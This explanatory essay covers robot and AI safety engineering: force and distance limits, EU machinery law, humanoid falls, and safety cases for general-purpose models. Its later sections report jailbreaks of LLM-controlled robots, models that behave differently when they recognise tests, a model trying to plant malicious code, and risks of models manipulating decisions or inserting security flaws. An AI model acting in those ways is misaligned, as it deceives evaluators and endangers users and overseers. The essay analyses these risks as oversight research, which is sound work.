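ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO finished a new edition in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The rules for robots that work beside people used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, says ISO has moved them into Part 2 of the standard.

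One way to protect people is to let the robot touch them but limit the force it can use. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 places on the body, based on the force at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kg) if the robot keeps pressing, and twice that for a brief blow.

Engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the impact goes into squeezing the tissue, which gives a peak force of

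F = v √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

Here v is the speed at which robot and person meet, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_h is its mass and m_r is the effective mass of the moving robot. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so if m_r is 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg. The force reaches 280 newtons at 0.54 m/s, about a third of walking pace, and the robot must stay below that speed wherever it could hit someone's chest.

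A learned controller can choose any movement, as long as conventional safety software caps the speed and force at the robot's joints. This is among the easiest ways to trust a complex controller paired with a simple checker, because the checker only has to measure the robot itself. The robot does not have to recognise people for the caps to work.

The formula covers blunt impacts. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so the motors could keep pushing after the first contact, and the robot has to detect the force and stop. A screwdriver concentrates the same force on a few square millimetres, so engineers have to limit pressure as well as force. No force limit that still lets a robot do useful work makes it safe for the robot to swing a knife near someone's face.

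### A protective distance

Many jobs are too slow to be worth automating at 0.54 m/s. The alternative is to let the robot move faster and keep it away from people. inmotion's *Cobot Safety* describes a robot that changes speed according to its distance from a person, and stops if that distance falls below a minimum. The minimum is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + M

The terms have these meanings:

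- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches.
- v_r is the speed at which the robot approaches.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the person crossing the limit to the robot starting to brake.
- T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- M is a margin for measurement errors, and for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them.

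Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds, travelling 0.2 metres as it brakes. The margins add up to 0.2 metres. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The person's movement accounts for 0.8 metres of this. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and S falls to about 0.8 metres. The robot can therefore keep working at a lower speed as someone comes closer.

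Like Mobileye's rule for the gap between cars, the formula gives the right distance only if the values in it are right. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 2 metres, so 1.3 metres is too short.

Now suppose the factory replaces a laser scanner with a camera and a learned person detector, which takes 0.3 seconds longer to reach a decision. The reaction time is now 0.4 seconds:

S = 1.6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.08 metres

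A circle of that radius covers about 14 square metres of floor, up from five, so the factory loses a good deal of space even if the detector never makes a mistake.

### When the learned detector is the safety function

Engineers still have a reason to want the camera. A typical safety scanner sweeps a single plane near the floor and stops the robot for pallets as well as people. A camera might ignore the pallet and detect someone leaning in above the scanner's beam.

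But the camera would then have a different role. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to help design safety functions. A robot with a learned controller and a laser scanner has conventional protection. If the robot stops only when a neural network detects a person, the AI is inside the safety function, and no simpler device will correct its mistakes.

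*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a component could get official approval in the EU. One of its examples is a test in which a sensor must detect a black cylinder. This test makes sense for a laser scanner because the scanner relies on reflected light. A dark object is close to the worst case, so a scanner that detects it should also detect someone in a pale shirt. A neural network, however, might only have learned to recognise black cylinders, in which case passing the test would not show whether it can detect a person crouching behind a trolley.

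Locherer and colleagues suggest that the certification body could build its own representative dataset and keep it from the developers. This would be a much better test, but the body would need new data for each attempt because developers learn something from every failure.

Detectors also fall far short of the reliability that robot makers expect. Robot safety functions have performance levels from a to e, and at level d the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. *More safety for humans and machines*, from the sensor maker SICK, explains that the old edition of ISO 10218 often required level d regardless of the application, whereas engineers now set a level for each function according to its risk. IBF Solutions says that very weak robots usually need only level b.

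Suppose people enter the robot's zone 20 times an hour and the detector misses one entry in 10,000. It then fails to protect someone 0.002 times an hour, which is 2,000 times the limit for performance level d. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly cover faults such as a broken relay, while a missed person is a performance insufficiency with nothing broken, though both put the person in the same danger.

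Monitoring after release can show that a safety case is wrong, but it may not protect the first person affected. Locherer and colleagues propose an indicator that counts how many frames in a row the detector misses someone, with an alarm after, say, five. At ten frames a second, five misses take half a second. In that time, the person and the robot in the example move 1.3 metres closer together, which is the entire original protective distance.

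### What European law will require, and when

Locherer and colleagues describe a procedure in which two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, apply to the detector together. The EU changed this a few months later:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules for high-risk systems |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
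| 2 August 2028 | Deadline by which AI requirements written into the Machinery Regulation must apply |

The first two dates come from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing by a French occupational risk organisation. The briefing gives vision systems that detect people as an example of what the change covers. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the European Commission to carry over the AI Act's relevant requirements and keep a consistent level of protection. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

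Trade unions object to the wait. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record to explain why. They argue that standards can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

Manufacturers will spend about 18 months under the new Machinery Regulation without its AI-specific requirements. The loss is smaller than it sounds because the AI Act's rules for such products were not yet in force. Those rules were due in August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, gives August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products generally. The general safety requirements for machinery also apply throughout the 18 months.

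The definitions may cause more trouble than the dates. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products) to examine safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the phrase. It could cover any network that learned from data, or only one that keeps learning after release. Under the narrower reading, a detector with fixed weights might avoid independent assessment, even though almost every difficulty with learned detectors also applies to those with fixed weights.

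The term "safety component" is also open to argument. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only purposes such as convenience or performance. A supplier might sell a person-detecting camera for routing robots smoothly around workers, but a factory might then rely on it to prevent collisions. Regulators would do better to judge the camera by what happens when it fails than by how the supplier describes it.

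Neither law requires a safety case. Locherer and colleagues think one is needed, because a notified body could then examine each claim and its evidence without retesting the whole system. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs recommended something similar for KAN in 2022, and added that regulators should set the top-level claims and let manufacturers choose the details beneath them. These proposals are sensible, but Locherer and colleagues do not apply the procedure to a real detector. They also expect serious costs for small companies and a possible shortage of qualified notified bodies.

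Detailed technical requirements are still in development. TR 5469 contains guidance and no binding requirements, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first as requirements for the same three uses of AI, to be used alongside existing safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* covers the second, which is guidance. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples, and comments on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

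### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a welding arm safe but may make a humanoid fall over. A study group at the engineering association IEEE found that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still (IEEE, 2025).

Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 70 kg. If it topples like a rigid pole, the top of its head reaches the floor at

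√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. That is 13 times the speed at which the arm in the earlier example could safely touch someone's chest. A real robot would bend at the joints and probably fall more slowly, but limits on the force of its motors would do little to soften the impact, because gravity is doing the work.

The fall also changes the protective distance. Suppose the robot takes 1.2 seconds to hit the floor after its power goes, and reaches 1.7 metres from where it stood. With the other values as before, S is

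1.6 × 1.3 + 0.1 + 1.7 + 0.2 ≈ 4.1 metres

The robot now needs about ten times as much floor space as the arm. If a factory keeps everyone out of that space, it separates people from the robot much as the fence did.

A better fallback is for the robot to crouch or sit before the power goes off. Alternatively, it could freeze its arms and keep balancing on a backup battery. Either way, people's safety depends on the balance controller working when something else has gone wrong, and in many humanoids that controller is a neural network trained in simulation. Engineers can't use a simple power switch as the last resort if the controller fails, because cutting the power makes the robot fall. They could instead build robots with a wide wheeled base, or with legs that fold down stably under gravity, but those robots would be less able to use stairs and narrow aisles.

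ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to the proposal published by BSI, the rules for driverless trucks exclude actively balanced robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

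The standard was a committee draft in mid-2026, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that it had no publication date. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, describes a three-year timeline starting in July 2025. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, so assessors would again have to judge manufacturers' safety arguments.

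ISO 25785-1 is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO 10218 has similar limits: ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes service robots and consumer products from Part 1, and ISO (2025) excludes places with public access from Part 2. This matters for the force limits because pain thresholds measured on healthy adults are a poor guide to safe forces for a toddler whose head is level with the robot's hand. A humanoid in a shop or a home is closer to the scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of ISO 13482 that was awaiting final approval in 2026.

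Manufacturers are going ahead with humanoid robots before the standards for them are complete. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a draft plan to formulate those standards by 2028. A separate Chinese initiative aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) also found gaps in the research. Most of the 121 studies it reviewed dealt with physical safety, with much less on cybersecurity and standards.

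### Robots without a fixed task

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Someone can tell a robot that uses such a model to clear the table, even though nobody programmed it for that table or those dishes.

The limits on force and distance still apply, because they do not depend on the task. But they only protect people from being hit or squeezed. A robot can stay within every force limit and still pour boiling water over someone's hand, put a plastic bowl on a hot stove or give a child a bottle of bleach.

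Conventional practice deals with such hazards one application at a time. ISO treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine because most of the danger depends on the tool it holds and the job it does. The engineer who installs the robot assesses those risks. When a robot takes open-ended spoken instructions, its owner may change the application several times an hour, and no engineer assesses the new one.

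Researchers have therefore tried to add safety layers that check movements or plans. *VLSA* (2025) presents a layer that checks movements with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that slows a robot as it nears a boundary. Let h be the distance that remains before the robot's hand enters a forbidden zone around an obstacle. The layer requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant. If α is 2 per second and the hand is 0.2 metres from the zone, it may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. At 0.05 metres, the limit is 0.1 m/s. When the model proposes something faster, the layer substitutes the nearest movement that satisfies the rule.

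In simulated tasks with obstacles, the layer improved obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. Safety and usefulness can therefore improve together, perhaps because a robot that knocks things over often fails at its task too. But the layer uses a vision-language model to find obstacles, so it protects only against those the model detects.

Other layers check the plan before the robot moves. This is necessary because the language model controlling a robot can be tricked into accepting harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three such robotic systems, including a commercial robot dog, with prompts that disguised the requests. They often got every request through.

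In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), the same group tested a defence called RoboGuard. A separate language model, which never receives the user's prompt, uses the robot's map of its surroundings to make general safety rules specific. For example, it might turn a rule against blocking emergency exits into a ban on parking in front of a particular door. It writes these specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen, and a conventional program then changes any plan that breaks them. Under attack, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, without loss of performance on safe plans.

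That is a large improvement, and the conventional program can be checked exactly. Its rules still come from a language model and a map, so it can't protect an exit that the map leaves out. At a 2.5% failure rate, if 1,000 robots each received one harmful instruction a week, up to 25 would carry it out. The figure comes from deliberate attacks, which should be rarer than ordinary mistakes, so it does not predict how often a household robot would hurt someone.

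Ordinary judgement about harm is difficult too. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ASIMOV, a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers built partly from hospital injury reports. They gave models written principles for robot behaviour and compared the models' answers with people's judgements. The best set of principles produced 84.3% agreement.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the results are percentages of test cases, while the limit for a conventional robot safety function is set in dangerous failures per hour. As with detection scores for cars, converting one into the other requires knowing how often a robot meets each kind of hazard. For now, restricting what the robot can reach is more defensible, because a robot without access to the stove, the knives or the medicine cupboard needs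 far less judgement about them.

### Robots compared with cars

Robots have an advantage over cars in speed and weight, except when they fall:

| | Arm beside a worker | Humanoid | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s walking, up to 7 m/s at the head in a fall | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Energy at that speed | 7.5 joules (15 kg) | About 580 joules in a fall (70 kg) | About 190,000 joules (2,000 kg) |
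| Effect of stopping | Usually safe, but can trap a hand | Can cause a fall | Usually safer, but can block traffic |

Low speed also makes perception easier. A robot arm has to detect people a metre or two away, while a car at 72 km/h may need to keep a gap of 40 metres. A false alarm stops the arm for a few seconds, whereas in a car it could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can therefore use a crude sensor that stops the arm for anything it detects.

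Someone who works beside a robot can have far more encounters with it in a year than a pedestrian has with robotaxis. A person who crosses in front of a robotaxi four times a day has about 1,500 encounters a year. If a robot arm reaches towards a worker's space once a minute, the worker has 96,000 encounters in a working year of 1,600 hours. For the same yearly chance of contact, the arm has to fail about 65 times less often per encounter. Contact with the arm will normally be much less severe than being hit by a car, but large industrial robots do kill people. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, so the count is a poor guide to the risk from humanoids.

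No one can turn those deaths into a useful rate either. US employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, but not how many hours their robots worked near people, so robots have no equivalent of Waymo's published mileage. To show with 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours near people, a manufacturer would need three million such hours without one, by the zero-failure rule. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to reach that total if someone were always nearby, and 30 years if people were nearby 5% of the time.

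Learning from incidents is harder too. Waymo runs its own cars, so it can collect their recordings and restrict the whole fleet within a day, but a robot maker usually sells its machines to factories. Locherer and colleagues warn that customers may be unable or unwilling to provide the monitoring and updates that a learned safety component needs. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports an estimate from Erikk Cass of iMerit that humanoids are about a decade behind automated vehicles in the infrastructure for learning from failures. iMerit benefits from that view because it sells data services to AI developers, but the difference in who owns the machines makes the estimate plausible.

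Companies that lease humanoids and maintain them remotely could close some of this gap, because they would have access to the whole fleet. Buyers could also write contracts that require records of hours worked near people, every contact and fall, and every time someone had to press the stop button. Workers are the people most likely to be hit, so they and their safety representatives would need to see those records too.

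## Does the approach extend to AI with no fixed task or setting?

A household can keep a robot away from the stove even if nobody knows what people will ask it to do. But general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed task or setting. The same model can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about a rash. Many also work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

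McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two ways of assessing AI. Safety engineers traditionally work "downstream", assessing a system in a specific context of use, such as the roads and weather a car will encounter. Researchers who study the most capable models work "upstream", assessing properties that matter in any application, such as whether a model could evade human control. Upstream tests cannot show that a model is safe in a particular hospital, and testing the model in that hospital reveals little about what it would do elsewhere. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a whole-system safety case for both narrow and general-purpose AI.

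### An operational domain for a language model

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain like those for automated cars. Khlaaf argues that auditors cannot assess a general model in the abstract because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

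The proposed domain has five categories:

- the field of application
- the people involved, from users to those who label the training data
- the parts of the system through which harm can arise, such as its data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as data and money

Assessors choose one application, work through combinations of the other categories and record the hazards they find. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add protective measures and rate it again.

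Khlaaf's starting lists contain 17 fields of application, eight main kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. That gives 8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064 combinations for a system used in one field and 18,088 for an assistant offered in all 17, before assessors consider the parts of the system.

Suppose an airline wants a general-purpose model to summarise its maintenance records, so that planners can see which faults keep coming back. The developer also sells the same model as a general assistant:

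| | Maintenance summaries | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise one aircraft's records from the past year | Whatever the user asks |
| Input | Records from the airline's own database | Any text, image or file |
| Users | 40 trained planners | Anyone with an account |
| Actions | Display text | Search the web, run programs, send messages |
| Fallback | Show the original records | Refuse, or refer the user to a person |

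Assessors can name the main hazard of the summaries, which is that the model leaves out a fault that needs repair. Conventional software can check for part of this by requiring that every part number in the summary appears in the records and that every defect the database marks as open appears in the summary. If a check fails, the planner sees the original records, which is a much safer fallback than stopping a car in traffic.

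Khlaaf does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, but here the airline can measure it. If specialists compare 3,000 representative summaries with the records and find no dangerous omission, the zero-failure rule puts the rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At 200 summaries a day, that could still mean one dangerous omission every five days, so mechanics should keep working from the originals.

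Nobody can draw a representative sample of 3,000 requests for the general assistant, because next month's users may want something new. A planner could also go beyond any assessed use with a single follow-up question about whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use. That seems right, but it protects people only if someone prevents unassessed uses. The airline can do that, but the developer of a general assistant has little reason to, since customers pay for its generality.

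### Controls inside and around the model

Limits on what an AI model may do are often called guardrails. A white paper from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy covers their growing place in discussions of AI risk. Guardrails can work inside a model or around it. The airline could train or instruct the model to discuss only maintenance records, but this inside control depends on the model's behaviour. The airline could also put the model behind a program that passes it only those records and gives it no internet access. This outside control works even if the model ignores its instructions.

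In 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, investigated four incidents in which its models' instructions did not match their test environment. The instructions for a set of cybersecurity tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The operating bound was written in the instructions but not enforced, as if a robotaxi's operators had excluded motorways on paper but left them on its map. After a separate incident in its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

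Bloomfield and Rushby give the general argument for this. Their "dependability" perspective requires a near-complete understanding of every component on which safety depends. They consider that infeasible for machine learning, so they want safety to depend on the model as little as possible. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, assurance comes from how developers train, test and restrict the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most real systems need some of both.

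They would layer guards around the model, as in a car, with conventional software as the last guard. For an agent that pays invoices, that software could block any payment above £500 or to an unknown account. But nobody can write a simple program that recognises bad advice about a rash, so a general assistant often can't have conventional software as its last guard.

Developers typically fill the gap by having one advanced AI agent monitor another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, so, as with a car's sensors, engineers can't simply multiply two monitors' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together.

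Outside controls also need someone to check that they are working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen exchanges with its models (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). Waymo, by contrast, recorded its first school-bus event within about a week. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can at least correct or withdraw it everywhere at once, but if it publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

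### When the system recognises the test

All evidence from tests rests on the assumption that the system acts in tests as it does in use. Engineers seldom have to defend this assumption for a pedestrian detector, which does not recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but recent general-purpose models often recognise tests without any such programming.

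In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

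A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

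That is the right objection, because a safety argument doesn't need the model to be unaware of tests. It needs the model to behave the same way regardless. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but only 5% of real ones, the tests will show a failure rate of

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%

but the rate in use will be

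0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%

or about 11 times higher. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

The error can also go the other way, if a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. In AISI's incident of July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model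 has recognised deserves less weight.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the argument has to rely so heavily on observed behaviour. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. If they are already 95% confident that conventional methods have removed its faults, they can expect about 10n more hours. Engineers may not be able to justify that prior confidence for learned components.

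This is a serious limit for a product that spreads quickly. Suppose a developer tests an assistant in ten million conversations without a serious failure, and users then hold a billion a week. The even chance of avoiding a serious failure covers only the next ten million conversations, which take less than two hours. The airline could instead start with one type of aircraft and add others as the record of safe use grows, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping.

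The Institute for Security and Technology reaches a similar conclusion about the most capable models in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It considers testing before release necessary, but wants control to centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Monitoring real use can also show whether the test results were representative. However, monitoring requires a way to recognise failures, and a missing part number is much easier to recognise than bad advice.

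### One developer's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed public attempts to decide whether the risk from general-purpose models is acceptable. One risk it considers is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where models doing important work for a powerful organisation could misuse their access, for example by manipulating decisions or inserting security flaws.

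Anthropic rates this risk as "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in February (Anthropic). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The rating is not an acceptance criterion, because "low" does not specify how much risk would make Anthropic stop. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating rose but the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic comes closer to a criterion for AI that speeds up AI research, which it expects to become a concern when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI assistance (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). That threshold concerns what models can do, so someone would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable.

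Anthropic can also revise its thresholds as it approaches them, which makes them a weaker commitment than limits it could change only with someone else's consent. It describes the policy behind the report as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic). The report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes the changes.

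The report is better on uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also states how likely it considers the claims in its argument. For example, it considers unnoticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

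Grades like these need numbers before readers can combine them. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" as 60% gets a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail (0.05 × 0.4). Another reader of the same grades, who takes them as 1% and 75%, gets 0.25%, an eighth of the first estimate.

It is harder to identify who is responsible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put their names to an earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as did two internal reviewers. Authors and reviewers are responsible for the analysis, but an accountable signatory also accepts the risk and has the authority to withdraw the model. For the August report, Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment of misalignment, which may uncover mistakes, but Claude cannot be held responsible for the decision.

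The outside review was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, worked only from the internal report and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That reflects well on both sides, but an auditor whose client can block publication is not fully independent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

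Hashim and colleagues also describe a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That requirement would not cover the part of this risk that arises before release. Anthropic did not plan to release its more capable "Model 2", but its staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data (SiliconANGLE). Unlike a robotaxi on a closed track, which endangers few people, a model can affect the security of a company's systems and the training of later models before any customer has used it. The decision to accept the risk therefore has to come before internal use.

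### Which uses meet the conditions

A safety case is always for a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note. A general assistant has no such context, but many uses of the same model do. For the method to carry over, a use has to meet these conditions:

- Software outside the model limits what it receives, who can use it and what it can do.
- Something simpler than the model, or a qualified person with enough time, can catch the dangerous errors before they cause harm.
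- Stopping is safe, and somebody can do it quickly.
- Test cases come from the same source as the real work, and monitoring confirms that the model performs as well in use as it did in the tests.
- A named person accepts the remaining risk of that use, against a criterion set beforehand. If the risk falls on outsiders, a public authority has a say.

The maintenance summaries can meet all of these. So can an agent that issues refunds of up to £50 based on a shop's own order records, because a conventional program can enforce the limit and the shop can reverse most mistakes.

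A coding agent is a borderline case. Its developers can confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reviewers can inspect each change before anyone uses it. But if a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, an agent that writes 20,000 lines a day creates 50 hours of review work each day. The original safety argument then holds only if the company slows the agent down. Otherwise, the company has to let other AI systems do most of the reviewing or accept code that nobody has read.

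An assistant that answers any question and acts on any website does not meet most of the conditions. Its developer can still reduce the risk with outside controls, such as requiring a person's approval for payments. The argument depends on trust in the model for everything those controls do not cover. The main evidence for that trust comes from tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.
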